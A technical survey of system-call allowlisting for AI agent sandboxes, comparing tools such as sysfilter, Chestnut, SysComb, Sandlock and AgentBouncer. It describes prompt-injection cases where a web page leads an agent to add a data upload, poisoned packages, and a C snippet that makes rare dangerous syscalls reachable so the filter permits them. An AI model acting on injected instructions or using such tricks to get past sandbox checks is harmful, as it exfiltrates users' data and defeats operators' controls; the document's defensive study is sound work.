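In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions placed in text it reads, such as a web page. Suppose a page about spreadsheet formats tells the agent that its program must upload the file to a "validation server". If the agent adds the upload to its C program, the analysis finds `socket`, `connect` and `sendto` in reachable code and puts them on the allowlist. The filter then allows the upload, however accurate the analysis is.

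A package's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, can poison the package by adding code that steals data from whoever installs it. A shared library can run such code in start-up functions, before the program's `main` function begins. Sysfilter includes these functions when it builds the call graph, so the system calls they need are added to the allowlist.

Hiding a system call from the analysis doesn't help an attacker if the tool fails closed. It is easier to make the call visible:

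```
if (argc > 1000) {
    syscall(101, 0, 0, 0, 0);      /* ptrace */
    syscall(165, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0);   /* mount */
}
```

Hardly anyone starts a program with a thousand arguments, so these lines almost never run. But the analysis has to allow for every input, and the system call numbers are constants that sysfilter's rule for `syscall()` can extract, so sysfilter adds both calls to the allowlist. Machine code that the program later downloads and runs could then use them, even though that code was not analyzed.

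One argument for these tools is that most dangerous programs start out benign. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the purpose of filtering as stopping a process after an attacker has compromised it, which can easily happen in an agent's sandbox. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract text from a downloaded PDF, and the agent runs mutool. If the PDF exploits a memory error, the attacker can make only the system calls that the analysis found in mutool's code. The list Chestnut derives from the binary would prevent the attacker from starting a shell, but it would still leave 108 of the 175 kernel flaws reachable on a kernel that had all of them.

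Canella and colleagues also tested Chestnut against code that was malicious from the start. They used a published attack from an SGX enclave, a protected region of memory on Intel processors. Code in an enclave can't make system calls directly, but this attack hijacks the program that hosts the enclave and makes them from there. Chestnut derived its list from the host program alone, so the malicious code had no influence on it. Chestnut blocked 279 of 349 calls, including those that start programs.

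A derived list gives the most protection when it comes from code that the attacker couldn't influence. In an agent's sandbox, this depends mainly on when the hostile material arrives:

| Attack | When the hostile material arrives | Effect of the derived list |
|---|---|---|
| A web page persuades the agent to add an upload to its program | before the analysis | permits the upload |
| The agent builds its program with a poisoned package | before the analysis | permits the calls in the package |
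| Someone poisons a package after the operator stored a list for the clean version | after the analysis | blocks calls that are not on the old list |
| A PDF exploits an honest converter | after the analysis | blocks calls that the converter's list lacks |
| A web page persuades the agent to send a private file with `curl` | after the analysis | permits the transfer, because `curl` needs the network |

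In the third case, the protection disappears if the sandbox automatically derives a new list for each update. Comparing the old and new lists before applying the new one could reveal the problem. If an update to a date-formatting package adds `connect` and `execve` to the list, the operator has reason to inspect the update before installing it.

The reply about honest programs is also weaker for Python scripts, because memory errors are rarer in them and the interpreter's broad allowlist would restrict an attacker much less than mutool's does.

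### Least privilege for a program and for a task

The principle of least privilege can apply to a program or to a task. Rossi and colleagues apply it to programs, writing that an application should ideally get only the system calls that its current and future operations need. Derived allowlists aim for this. Saltzer and Schroeder's original wording refers to the job at hand, which for an agent comes from the user's request.

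The system calls a program can make may differ from those the user's task requires, even when the program isn't malicious. FFmpeg can read videos from the internet, so an exact list for FFmpeg includes the networking calls, but converting a file on the local disk doesn't require them. A task can also require calls that a program used for part of it doesn't need. For example, an agent needs network access to publish a website, but the small program it writes to check the links between local pages doesn't.

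A task's privileges also concern particular files and servers, not just system calls. Let $O$ be the set of files, addresses and other objects that the rest of the sandbox leaves within reach. A filter with an exact list, checking only call numbers, permits every combination in

$$G \times O$$

that makes sense to the kernel. The task might need only a small subset $T$ of these combinations, such as opening `expenses.csv` for reading. If the project folder has 5,000 files, the filter lets the program open all of them, even though $G$ contains no unnecessary call. Narrowing $O$ requires rules for files and network addresses, which a derived allowlist doesn't provide.

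Whether a limit is based on the program or the task matters most when the code is hostile. If a user asks only for a total, but instructions on a malicious web page lead the agent to add an upload, a limit based on the program allows the upload because it is now part of the program, while one based on the task blocks it. Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to inferring an agent's policy from its code applies here, since an attacker may have influenced the code but not the user's request.

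An operator could still use a derived list as a warning sign. If the user asked for a total and the program's list contains `connect`, for example, someone could review the code before it runs. But over-approximation makes this less useful. At least 63% of the Debian programs that DeMarinis and colleagues analyzed had `socket` on their lists, so a check for networking calls would also flag many programs that never use the network.

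## Tightening the list with test runs and execution phases

A static list has to cover every system call a program might make at any point while it runs. Test runs can show which of the listed calls the program makes in practice. Dividing execution into phases can show when it needs them. For example, a web server opens its port once, at start-up, and does not need the calls for opening a port after that. Both methods shorten the list, but each can also remove a call that the program needs.

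### Adding and removing calls after a trace

Chestnut's optional second stage, which Canella and colleagues call Finalyzer, runs the program under a tracer:

1. The tracer starts the program and installs a filter that reports its system calls.
2. When the program makes a call for the first time, the kernel pauses it and notifies the tracer.
3. The tracer records the number, lets the call proceed and allows the same call from then on.
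4. Finalyzer compares the recording with the static list. It adds the calls that the static analysis missed and, if the user chooses, removes those that the program never made.

Tracing raised the time for one simple call from 1,358 to 17,103 processor cycles. This slowdown hardly matters, because developers run Finalyzer on benign programs before release.

Adding missing calls to the allowlist prevents failures. `git diff` and `git log` launch other programs, which needed calls that git's static list lacked. Both commands worked once Finalyzer had added those calls.

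Removing calls is riskier. Let $S$ be the static list and $D$ the recorded calls. Adding the missed calls gives $S \cup D$, and removing every call that the recording lacks then gives

$$(S \cup D) \cap D = D$$

The result is the same as the recording, so the static analysis adds nothing. For Nginx, this would cut Chestnut's list of 106 calls roughly in half, but it would probably drop `unlink`, which Nginx needs only when its cache is full. A more cautious user could remove only a few dangerous calls that no test triggered, such as `execve`, and keep the rest.

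### Checking rare calls as they happen

Zhan, Yu and colleagues' tool sysverify, described in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, keeps rare calls on the list but checks them at run time. It allows a program's common calls, those recorded in its 100 test runs, without a check. When the program makes any other listed call, a kernel module does the following:

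1. Confirm that the call comes from the program it monitors.
2. Read the program's stack, which holds the return addresses of all the functions still in progress.
3. Work out from these addresses which library functions led to the call.
4. Compare this path with the paths that the static analysis found through the library.
5. Refuse the call if no path matches. If one does, allow the call and stop checking it in future.

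The average program could make only 14 of its 87 listed system calls without a check. All 100 test programs ran correctly, and checking added about 1% to their running time. In another mode, sysverify checks only the system calls that depend on a guess about an indirect call.

The check is meant to catch attackers who exploit a memory error and jump straight to a `syscall` instruction, which leaves the stack without the usual chain of return addresses. Zhan and colleagues concede that an attacker who can overwrite the whole stack could forge a valid chain. They argue that this is difficult, partly because the program would then return to its normal code, which could crash it or end the attack. They also recompile the libraries so that an attacker doesn't know where each function is.

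Once a program has made one legitimate `execve`, an attacker can make others without a check. The check also does little against code that is hostile from the start. If an agent follows instructions on a web page to add an upload to its program, the program calls `connect` through the library in the normal way, and the path matches. Recompiling the libraries also hides little, since the agent's code can usually read the library files.

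### Tests written by a language model

Ahn and colleagues try to make recordings more complete by producing far more tests. A language model first writes scenarios for using an application, based on the application's documentation and Stack Overflow questions. The system varies these scenarios, has the model turn them into test programs, runs them and records the system calls. The forum questions add unusual uses and configuration mistakes that the documentation may not mention.

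The number of available questions differs greatly between applications. Stack Overflow was the source of 111,815 of the 114,718 test programs for PostgreSQL, compared with 1,488 of the 5,179 for Memcached. The method may therefore work best for software that many people have asked about.

The filter allows every call that appears in either the static list or the recording, which prevents some failures but doesn't remove unneeded calls from the static list. For Nginx built with musl, adding the recorded calls to Chestnut's list raises the number of allowed calls from 123 to 127. Ahn and colleagues accept this because they consider a crash worse than a slightly larger attack surface. To regain some security, they want to count how often an application makes calls that only the static analysis found, and raise an alarm when the count passes a threshold.

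In their measurements, the tests triggered 71 of the 127 calls allowed for Nginx, which leaves 56 to watch. Their partly manual reference set lists 99 calls that Nginx needs, 28 more than the tests triggered, so up to 28 of the 56 could cause false alarms. For Memcached, up to 37 of 57 could. Apache's tests triggered as many calls as its reference set contains, so false alarms should be rare there.

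The threshold is also hard to choose. An attacker needs only one `execve` to start a shell, so the alarm would have to go off at the first call. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but might miss the attack. Even an immediate alarm doesn't stop the call unless the filter pauses it while a supervising process decides whether to allow it.

Ahn and colleagues have built the test generator and recorded five applications, but much of this system does not exist yet. They describe how to merge the lists but report results only for the recordings, and they still plan to build the counter and alarm.

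### Code that runs only once

The five applications are widely used servers with manuals and forum questions, which a program that an agent has just written lacks. A model could write tests from the source code and the user's request instead, but there are other obstacles. None of these studies tested agent-written code, so what follows is inference.

The tests have to run before the filter exists, so a hostile program can do the damage that the filter should prevent during the first test. The sandbox would have to test the program in a disposable environment, with copies of the files and no network connection. A program that needs the network would then fail at `connect`, and the recording would lack every call that normally follows. Hostile code could also check whether the network is available and behave harmlessly if it isn't.

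If the program finishes its task in the disposable environment, the sandbox can often copy out the result, which leaves no second run for the filter to protect.

The tests may not be independent of the program either. If a malicious web page has led the agent to treat uploading the file as part of the task, the agent may also write a test for the upload. The recording would then include the networking calls, which would look like common, legitimate behavior.

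Test runs make more sense for programs that stay on the machine, such as `git`, `curl` or a file converter. An operator can test these once, without any hostile input, and use the result for many tasks. The same applies to a tool that the agent writes for repeated use, if someone reviews it first.

### Start-up and serving

Temporal specialization gives a program different lists for different phases. Most research on it concerns servers, which first read their configuration, open a port and launch worker processes, and then handle requests in a loop. Attackers usually take over a server by sending it a malicious request, so the takeover happens after startup.

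Rajagopalan and colleagues describe a memory error in Nginx that let remote attackers take over a worker process, from which they might have attacked the kernel through a flaw involving `clone`. Nginx needs `clone` to start, so an allowlist for the whole program has to include it, but an allowlist for handling requests could leave it out.

TSP, the tool that works from source code, relies on a person to name the function where serving begins. This can go wrong. For the Bind name server, TSP's developers chose a function that returns before the server shuts down. The clean-up code then calls `epoll_ctl`, which the filter blocks, and the server stops abruptly. SysPart, Rajagopalan and colleagues' own tool, finds the boundary in the binary:

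1. Find every loop in the program and its libraries.
2. Run the server with simple requests, and measure how long each thread spends in each outermost loop.
3. Treat the loop where a thread spends the most time as its main loop.
4. Work out which system calls the code in that loop, and the code after it, can make.
5. Rewrite the binary so that it installs a filter just before the loop.

SysPart found the main loops of all six test servers just by starting them and letting them wait. It looks for a loop in every thread, because an attacker who controls a restricted thread might trick an unrestricted one into making a forbidden call. Memcached has six such loops besides the one that handles requests.

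The table shows how many calls SysPart and the repaired version of TSP allow, first for everything from `main` onward and then for the serving phase alone.

| Server | SysPart: from `main` | SysPart: serving | TSP: from `main` | TSP: serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | 112 | 103 | 100 | 83 |
| Apache | 92 | 92 | 94 | 80 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 93 | 95 | 76 |
| Memcached | 98 | 85 | 100 | 85 |
| Nginx | 108 | 104 | 109 | 100 |
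| Redis | 92 | 85 | 91 | 83 |
| **Average** | **99.5** | **93.7** | **98.2** | **84.5** |

Separating the phases shortens SysPart's lists by about 6% and TSP's by about 14%. Part of this difference is because SysPart's serving phase includes clean-up code that TSP omits. With TSP's definition of serving, SysPart would allow 91 calls on average, and 80 instead of 93 for Lighttpd.

Even a small reduction can matter if it removes calls that attacks need. Rajagopalan and colleagues checked the lists against 535 shellcodes, short pieces of machine code that attackers run after taking over a program. For Memcached, SysPart's list for the serving phase stops 77% of them, compared with 17% for sysfilter's whole-program list. For Nginx, the figures are 30% and 13%. SysPart excludes `execve` from Memcached's serving phase but not from Nginx's, which probably explains much of the difference between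 its results for the two servers.

### Fifteen phases that look alike

B-Side can divide any compiled program into phases, not just a server, and does so without running it. Thévenon and colleagues turn the program's control flow into an automaton, a set of states in which each system call moves the program to another state:

1. Label each link in the control flow with the system calls that the program can make there. Most links get no label.
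2. Convert the result into an equivalent automaton with no unlabelled links, in which a given call always leads from one state to the same next state.
3. Merge closely connected states into phases, and list the calls that the program can make in each.

For Nginx, this took 20 minutes and produced 15 phases. Four of them consist of at most 48 bytes of code and allow a single call each. Nginx spends nearly all its time in the other eleven, which each allow 79 to 83 of the program's 93 calls. Switching lists would therefore block only 11% to 15% of the calls on the whole-program list.

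The loose call graph is probably the main reason. If the analysis can't rule out that an indirect call in the request loop reaches the start-up function that opens a port with `bind`, it has to allow `bind` while the server handles requests. A few such links make most of the program reachable from almost everywhere. The phases then contain nearly the same code, and each of the eleven large ones covers about 840 kilobytes.

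Per-phase lists need a more precise call graph than a whole-program list does. Nginx uses `bind`, so a mistaken link from the request loop to `bind` adds nothing to the whole-program list, but it lengthens the list for serving. The comparison between SysPart and TSP is consistent with this. Access to source code shortened the lists from `main` onward by about one call on average, but it shortened the serving lists by more than six, even with the same definition of serving.

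*PhaseSeed* tightens the graph with the pointers it finds by running the start-up phase. The developer only has to supply a configuration and mark the point in the source code where serving begins.

In the paper's example, a server can compress its responses with gzip. If gzip is off, a pointer that could have led to `gzip_init` leads only to `default_init`. The analysis can then leave out both `gzip_init` and `gzip_handler`, which only `gzip_init` would have installed. If the serving phase can also call a start-up function, the tool analyzes that function again, because it may receive different arguments.

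The resulting list is valid only for that configuration, so an administrator who turns gzip on has to derive it again. The method improved system call filtering only slightly, blocking nine more calls across all the applications tested.

### Filters that can only tighten

Seccomp further reduces the benefit of phases, because a process can never relax its filter. If it could, an attacker who had taken over the process could relax the filter too. The start-up filter therefore has to allow every system call the program will need later.

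Let $S_{\text{init}}$ be the calls needed for start-up and $S_{\text{serv}}$ those needed for serving. Seccomp can enforce

$$S_{\text{init}} \cup S_{\text{serv}} \quad\text{and then}\quad S_{\text{serv}}$$

but not $S_{\text{init}}$ followed by $S_{\text{serv}}$, unless start-up already needs every serving call. For example, a small server might need `openat`, `read`, `bind`, `listen` and `clone` to start, and `accept4`, `read`, `write` and `close` to serve. Seccomp would have to allow all eight different calls at first, and could then reduce the list to four. It would also have to allow the call that installs the second filter. This is acceptable for most servers, since attacks usually come after start-up.

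Returning to earlier phases is a bigger problem, because all the phases in such a cycle need the same list. According to Thévenon and colleagues' figures, each of Nginx's eleven large phases can lead to all the others, directly or through other phases. The four small phases allow only one call each, so under seccomp the large phases' shared list would leave out at most four of the 93 calls, instead of the 10 to 14 expected from the separate lists. Thévenon and colleagues recommend changing the kernel or using a separate monitoring process instead.

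*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) proposes such a kernel change. eBPF is a more capable successor to the BPF language used in seccomp filters. Its programs can store data between runs, so a single filter could keep the current phase in a variable. When the server finishes starting up, it makes a dummy system call, and the filter switches from $S_{\text{init}}$ to $S_{\text{serv}}$. According to Rossi and colleagues, the patch did not get enough support from kernel developers to be merged into Linux.

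### Switching lists with SysComb

SysComb, which Rossi and colleagues published in August 2026, switches lists using eBPF features that Linux already has. It needs version 6.6 or later but no changes to the kernel or the program. SysXCHG, by comparison, needs a modified kernel and swaps filters only when a process starts a new program. SysComb gives each thread its own state:

1. The developer names the functions or addresses where the program enters a new state.
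2. SysComb places a probe at each of these points, so the kernel runs a short eBPF program whenever a thread reaches one.
3. That program records the thread's new state in a table inside the kernel.
4. When the thread makes a system call, another eBPF program looks up the state and its list. If the call isn't on the list, the kernel returns an error without carrying it out.

The developer can choose a seccomp-like strategy, which only removes calls from the list, or a least-privilege strategy, which allows each state just the calls it needs and so can add calls back when the state changes.

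If the list can grow, an attacker who takes over a thread could jump to a function that activates a looser list. SysComb therefore accepts only state changes that occurred during its test runs. An attacker can still follow those changes. For example, if a thread normally goes back to waiting after handling a request, the attacker can make it do the same and gain the system calls allowed in that state. Against an attacker who knows this, the least-privilege strategy should offer little more protection than the seccomp-like one, which allows the calls of every state the thread can still reach.

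Rossi and colleagues divided the runs of nine servers into four states. The table shows how much each strategy shortened the lists on average, compared with one list for the whole run.

| State | Seccomp-like | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0% | 35.2% |
| Waiting for connections | 11.8% | 48.0% |
| Handling a request | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| Cleaning up | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The least-privilege strategy, which allows the list to grow again, has the smallest advantage over the seccomp-like strategy while a server handles a request, when attacks are most likely. In that phase, its list is only slightly shorter.

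The researchers also examined 45 known kernel flaws. For 17 of them, the list for handling requests protected more of the nine servers than a single list did. For example, one flaw reached through `bind` was exposed in all nine servers under the single list but in only five under the list for handling requests. Phases made no difference to the ten flaws reached through `execve` and `execveat`, which remained exposed in three servers. The lists for handling requests also blocked 98 more of the 535 shellcodes per server on average, an increase of 27.8%.

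A very short system call took 166 nanoseconds without a filter, 217 with seccomp and 487 with SysComb in the mode that blocks calls. The effect on servers was smaller because they also do other work. For seven of the nine servers, the 90th-percentile response time was less than 4% longer than with seccomp. It was about 10% longer for Apache and about 13% longer for Nginx, at 8.4 milliseconds instead of 7.4. The largest absolute delay, which Rossi and colleagues stress, was 2.2 milliseconds for Bind. That was only 0.68% of Bind's response time, which understates the relative slowdown for Apache and Nginx.

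SysComb builds its lists from test runs, not static analysis. The test suites covered an average of 79.3% of each application's code, so the lists may lack calls that the remaining code needs. Rossi and colleagues ran the same suites again while enforcing SysComb's whole-program lists and saw no errors, but repeating the same tests is unlikely to reveal a call that the first run never triggered.

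SysComb can also enforce lists from other tools, so an operator could combine it with SysPart's static analysis. That would lower the risk of breaking the server, but the lists would probably shrink by closer to SysPart's 6% than to the 21% SysComb achieved with recordings.

Several limits make SysComb awkward to use on code an agent writes. It needs administrator rights to load its eBPF programs, though the confined program can run without those rights. Its probes work on machine code, so for a Python or JavaScript program, someone who knows the interpreter's internals has to choose where to place them. It also can't yet distinguish between the lightweight threads that languages such as Go run inside one operating system thread. Finally, someone has to name the points where the state changes, and nobody has done that for a program the agent has just written.

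A short program that reads a file, prints a result and exits has an obvious phase boundary at the start of `main`. Most of its list comes from start-up code. Chestnut's list for `true` has 32 calls with start-up included and three without it, which suggests how much a filter could remove when `main` starts. The second list can be a subset of the first, so ordinary seccomp can enforce both. The sandbox would still need the first filter from launch, because a poisoned library can run its own code before `main`.

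## Using derived allowlists in an agent's sandbox

Agent sandboxes commonly use seccomp with the same rules for every program the agent runs. Deriving an allowlist for each program would be stricter, but the agent would have to wait for the analysis, and the list would still not reflect what the user asked for.

### What current sandboxes refuse

Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist, so it refuses every system call that no rule permits. Docker made the allowlist broad so that it would suit most applications, and says the profile disables only about 44 of more than 300 calls. The refused calls include those for loading kernel modules, mounting file systems and using io_uring, which has had flaws that let programs break out of containers.

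The profile also checks a few arguments. It permits `socket` except for `AF_ALG`, a socket type that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic code, because a flaw there (CVE-2026-31431) could let programs in a container gain higher privileges. A filter from sysfilter checks only call numbers, and a custom profile in Docker replaces the default one. An operator who switched a networked program to its derived list would therefore block many more calls but allow `AF_ALG` sockets again.

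The open-source tool ai-jail, which confines coding agents, uses a denylist. On x86-64, *ai-jail 0.9.0* refuses 43 calls, or 48 in its stricter lockdown mode, and permits all others. According to a comment in the source code, agents run arbitrary compilers, language runtimes and tools, so nobody can predict which calls they will need. Most of the refused calls control the kernel, help a program escape from the sandbox, appear often in kernel exploits or reveal information about the host.

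The list has a gap typical of denylists. It blocks `adjtimex`, which adjusts the system clock, but not `clock_adjtime`, which can do the same. The gap does little harm because changing the clock also requires an administrator privilege, but Docker's allowlist does not have this gap.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses seccomp mainly to control network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the commands Codex starts, such as `git` or a test runner, inherit its limits, and that in the usual mode for local work they can change files only in the workspace. On Linux, bubblewrap restricts these commands' view of the file system. According to OpenAI's *linux sandbox* documentation, Codex then adds a seccomp filter for the network. An older version of the filter refuses calls such as `connect` and `accept`. A later change added a mode that permits internet sockets so that programs can reach a proxy,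 but refuses the local sockets that connect programs on the same machine.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who host agents themselves use isolated environments, such as virtual machines, with network access only to approved addresses. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel does not directly take over the host.

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that the sandbox Anthropic developed for its agent Claude Code is limited by its single fixed policy, which is hard to adapt to what the user wants at a given moment. A derived allowlist would at least vary with the program.

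### From source code to a running program

Suppose a user asks for the total of one column in `expenses.csv`, and the agent writes a C program to calculate it. A sandbox could derive and apply a list as follows:

1. The agent compiles the program and keeps its symbols. The compiler runs under a list that the operator stored earlier.
2. The sandbox copies the binary to a place where the agent can't change it. Otherwise, hostile code could replace the file after the analysis.
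3. The sandbox computes a hash of the binary and its libraries, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and looks for a stored list with that hash.
4. If there is none, an analysis tool derives a list and the sandbox stores it. The tool should run in a sandbox of its own, because a malformed binary might exploit a flaw in it.
5. A small launcher installs the filter and starts the copied binary.
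6. If the kernel refuses a call, the sandbox tells the agent which one.

As in Confine, the filter has to permit the `execve` that starts the program, but a supervising process like Sandlock's could allow the launcher's `execve` and refuse any later ones.

The error that the filter returns for a refused call also matters. Since version 2.34, glibc has used `clone3` to start threads and processes. It falls back to the older `clone` if the error means that `clone3` does not exist, but if the error means that the program lacks permission, the operation fails. ai-jail returns a permission error for every call it refuses, so its developers left `clone3` off the denylist to avoid breaking all multithreaded programs. If a derived filter omits a call by mistake, it could do less damage by returning the error for a nonexistent call where the library has a fallback.

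The sandbox should also clear the `LD_PRELOAD` environment variable, which makes the loader add a library that the program's file does not name. The filter would still restrict an unanalyzed library, but the program might fail if the library needed a system call missing from the allowlist.

### Analysis time and caching

In tests by Wang and Zheng, Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds to start and run a trivial command, roughly 5 milliseconds more than running it without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. DeMarinis and colleagues report a median analysis time of about 30 seconds for sysfilter, about 5,000 times as long as Sandlock took.

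B-Side is much slower. Thévenon and colleagues report total times of 7 to 25 minutes for their six applications, with peak memory use between 2.4 and 11.9 gigabytes. Wang and Zheng's test machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the analysis of Redis or Memcached. Thévenon and colleagues did not prioritize speed because they see the analysis as something done once for each binary. That is reasonable for a server that runs for months, but an agent may rebuild its program after every edit.

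Caching can avoid most of the repeated work. For example, an agent might run 60 commands in a session. Fifty use ten installed programs, and the other ten run six different binaries that the agent built from its own program.

| What the sandbox stores | Analyses during the session | At 30 seconds each | At 7 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 minutes | 7 hours |
| Each list, under the file's hash | 16 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |
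| The same, with installed programs analyzed in advance | 6 | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |

Sandlock would add about 0.3 seconds to the whole session.

Storing allowlists by hash doesn't help with a new binary, but storing library summaries does. Thévenon and colleagues report that a statically linked program that only prints "hello world" has about 32,000 basic blocks, while Nginx has 83,000. Nearly all of the small program's code must come from libraries, so a stored summary of glibc would leave little to analyze. Thévenon and colleagues give no analysis times for such a case.

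The hash must cover everything the analysis relied on, including the libraries, any plugins, configuration files such as `nsswitch.conf`, and the version of the analysis tool. A build that embeds the current time gets a new hash even if its code has not changed. Hashing only the instructions would avoid this, but would miss changes to function pointer tables in the data.

### When the analysis takes too long

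Thévenon and colleagues set a three-hour time limit for B-Side's analyses. An agent's sandbox would need a limit of perhaps a minute, so more analyses would fail than in their tests.

If symbolic execution times out, running the program without a filter would be the worst response, because a hostile author could add branches to force a timeout and escape the restrictions. Refusing to run the program is safe but would block many harmless programs.

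A better response is to run the program under a fixed fallback list written by the operator, which might exclude network access and starting other programs. A program that needs more could run in a virtual machine. The analysis can continue in the background, so the next run of the same binary can use the list derived for it. Sysfilter could serve as a faster fallback, but its lists have sometimes lacked calls that programs need.

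### Sandlock's case for decisions at run time

Wang and Zheng argue that no fixed policy can be enough, however quickly a tool produces it. They write that an agent generates its behavior as it works, whereas "a static policy must be fixed before the agent decides what to run". In their example, `npm install` needs network access and must write to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither privilege. The software that runs the agent often has information that no configuration file contains, such as which tool the agent is using and whether the current step should start a program.

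Sandlock therefore makes each decision at the earliest point where it has enough information:

- Landlock enforces the rules that the operator can state in advance. This Linux feature lets an ordinary process give up access to files, TCP ports and other processes. Unlike seccomp, it can permit one directory and refuse another.
- A seccomp filter refuses a small set of calls for which Landlock has no equivalent rule.
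- A supervising process decides cases that depend on the details of a call, such as the address a program wants to connect to. It can also tighten the rules while the program runs.

Unlike a seccomp filter, the supervisor can check arguments passed by pointer. When a program asks to connect, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so another thread can't substitute a different address after the check. If Sandlock can't decide safely, it refuses the call.

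Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten tests of permitted and forbidden actions. Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Checking network messages in the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to each exchange, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. These tests show that Sandlock enforces its rules, but they don't measure how often a real operator's rules would stop an attack.

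Wang and Zheng's argument is strongest against a single policy for a whole session. A derived list is different because the tool computes it after the agent has written the program. But it doesn't solve the problem in the `npm` example. If the tests are also written in JavaScript, both steps run on Node.js, and analyzing the binary produces the same list for both.

Wang and Zheng do not expect Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and its short denylist leaves most system calls available. They recommend small virtual machines for servers that run hostile programs from several customers. A derived allowlist could add some protection on a developer's laptop by reducing the amount of kernel code that a hijacked file converter can reach.

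### AgentBouncer's case for judging each request

*AgentBouncer*, by Joos and Pradel, relies even less on fixed rules. Each request consists of an operation and its target, such as opening a particular file for writing. The system decides most requests using sixty stored rules and a record of earlier decisions. It uses a language model to judge the rest by how necessary and how safe they are for the user's task.

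The model should refuse anything unsafe, even if the task seems to require it. The less necessary an operation looks, the stronger the evidence must be that it is safe. The model receives the user's request, the agent's current command and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the output of earlier commands, where an attacker may have placed instructions.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software bugs. Without supervision, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 10.59% succeeded. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, a difference of slightly more than one task in 85.

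Supervision added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to the average task, or 79% more time and 38% more cost. An average task required 28,167 decisions, but the model made only 7.8 of them. Without the stored rules and earlier decisions, the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

Joos and Pradel tested fixed rules alone by removing the model and blocking everything that the 60 stored rules did not permit. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. This shows that their general-purpose rules are not enough on their own, but other fixed policies might work. The rules blocked changes to the project's own files, which an operator would permit for a coding task. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

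AgentSpec, an earlier defense that checks commands against handwritten rules, is further evidence against broad fixed policies. It let 28.82% of the attacks succeed and reduced task success to 63.53% in runs without attacks. One of its rules blocked all use of Python, which stopped many attacks but also kept the agent from testing its work.

A derived allowlist would probably have stopped few of the 340 attacks. Many of them misused ordinary file and network operations, and a filter that checks only call numbers treats harmful and harmless deletions the same way. The tasks also relied heavily on Python, whose interpreter needs a broad allowlist.

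AgentBouncer's weakness is that an attacker may influence the model's decisions. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the hostile text was part of the task description, which the model reads, and 7.06% of the time otherwise. Like Wang and Zheng, Joos and Pradel trust the kernel, so AgentBouncer is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

### Code analysis with adjustable sandboxes

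Adam and colleagues analyze code in advance, but they look for library functions rather than system calls. A `write` call might change a file, send data over the network or pass it to another program. The library function that leads to the call usually shows which.

Their system checks the tools that developers write for agents. Before anyone uses a tool, static analysis summarizes its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data. When the agent tries to use the tool, the system compares this summary with a policy for the user's current request. If the user is working on secret code, for example, the policy can forbid any tool that might use the network.

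Static analysis can't always determine whether a tool will comply with a policy. For example, a policy may permit changes only inside the project folder, but the file's path is often unknown until the tool runs. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the path against the current policy. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that the tool can't alter the sandboxes' settings.

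Adam and colleagues compared several methods on three recorded sessions, each with a harmless and a harmful version. A fixed sandbox around all the tools made the right decision in three of the six cases, static analysis alone in five, and the combination in all six. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but static analysis's one mistake is typical of over-approximation. It blocked a legitimate change because it could not rule out that the tool would write elsewhere.

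The prototype works only for tools written in Rust whose developers add the small sandboxes. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, and they do not analyze the contents of shell commands. They also assume a suitable policy already exists.

### A ceiling for the task

In Adam and colleagues' design, the code analysis establishes what a tool might do, and a policy based on the user's request decides whether it may. A sandbox could use derived allowlists in the same way. It would treat the list as the program's request for system calls and grant only the calls that also fall under a ceiling, a maximum set for the user's task. If $S$ is the derived list and $C$ is the ceiling, the program gets

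$$S \cap C$$

None of these groups tested this rule, so what follows is inference. The invented example below applies the rule to the program that totals the column in `expenses.csv`.

| Kind of call | Number | Program needs it | On derived list | Under ceiling | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, memory and exit | 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opening, reading and writing files | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
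| Clocks and signals | 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Network connections | 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Starting programs | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| Deleting and renaming files | 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Other local work | 30 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Total** | **56** | **16** | **24** | **53** | **21** |

The derived list alone would permit 8 calls that the program doesn't need, including those for the network and for starting programs. The ceiling alone would permit 37 unneeded calls. Permitting only the calls that are in both leaves 5 unneeded calls, all for clocks and signals.

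The ceiling can block the network calls without breaking the program, because they were on the derived list by mistake. This corrects over-approximation where the extra calls are most dangerous. The program fails only if it needs a call that the ceiling blocks, and the sandbox then detects the attempt to make that call. Such an attempt is better evidence of a problem than an entry on the derived list, where calls such as `socket` often appear without being needed.

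Seccomp can enforce the rule without merging the lists, because the kernel applies the strictest result when a process has several filters. The sandbox can install the ceiling's filter at the start of the task and add each program's filter before running it. The ceiling has to permit the call that installs the second filter, and it can also contain argument checks, such as Docker's rule for `AF_ALG`, which still apply whatever the derived list permits.

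If a malicious web page causes the agent to add an upload to the program, the derived list permits the network calls, but the ceiling still blocks them. A hostile author can get every call the ceiling permits by writing code that appears to use them all, so only the ceiling limits code that is hostile from the start. The derived list helps when a malformed `expenses.csv` takes over a benign program, because it blocks 32 of the 53 calls that the ceiling would permit.

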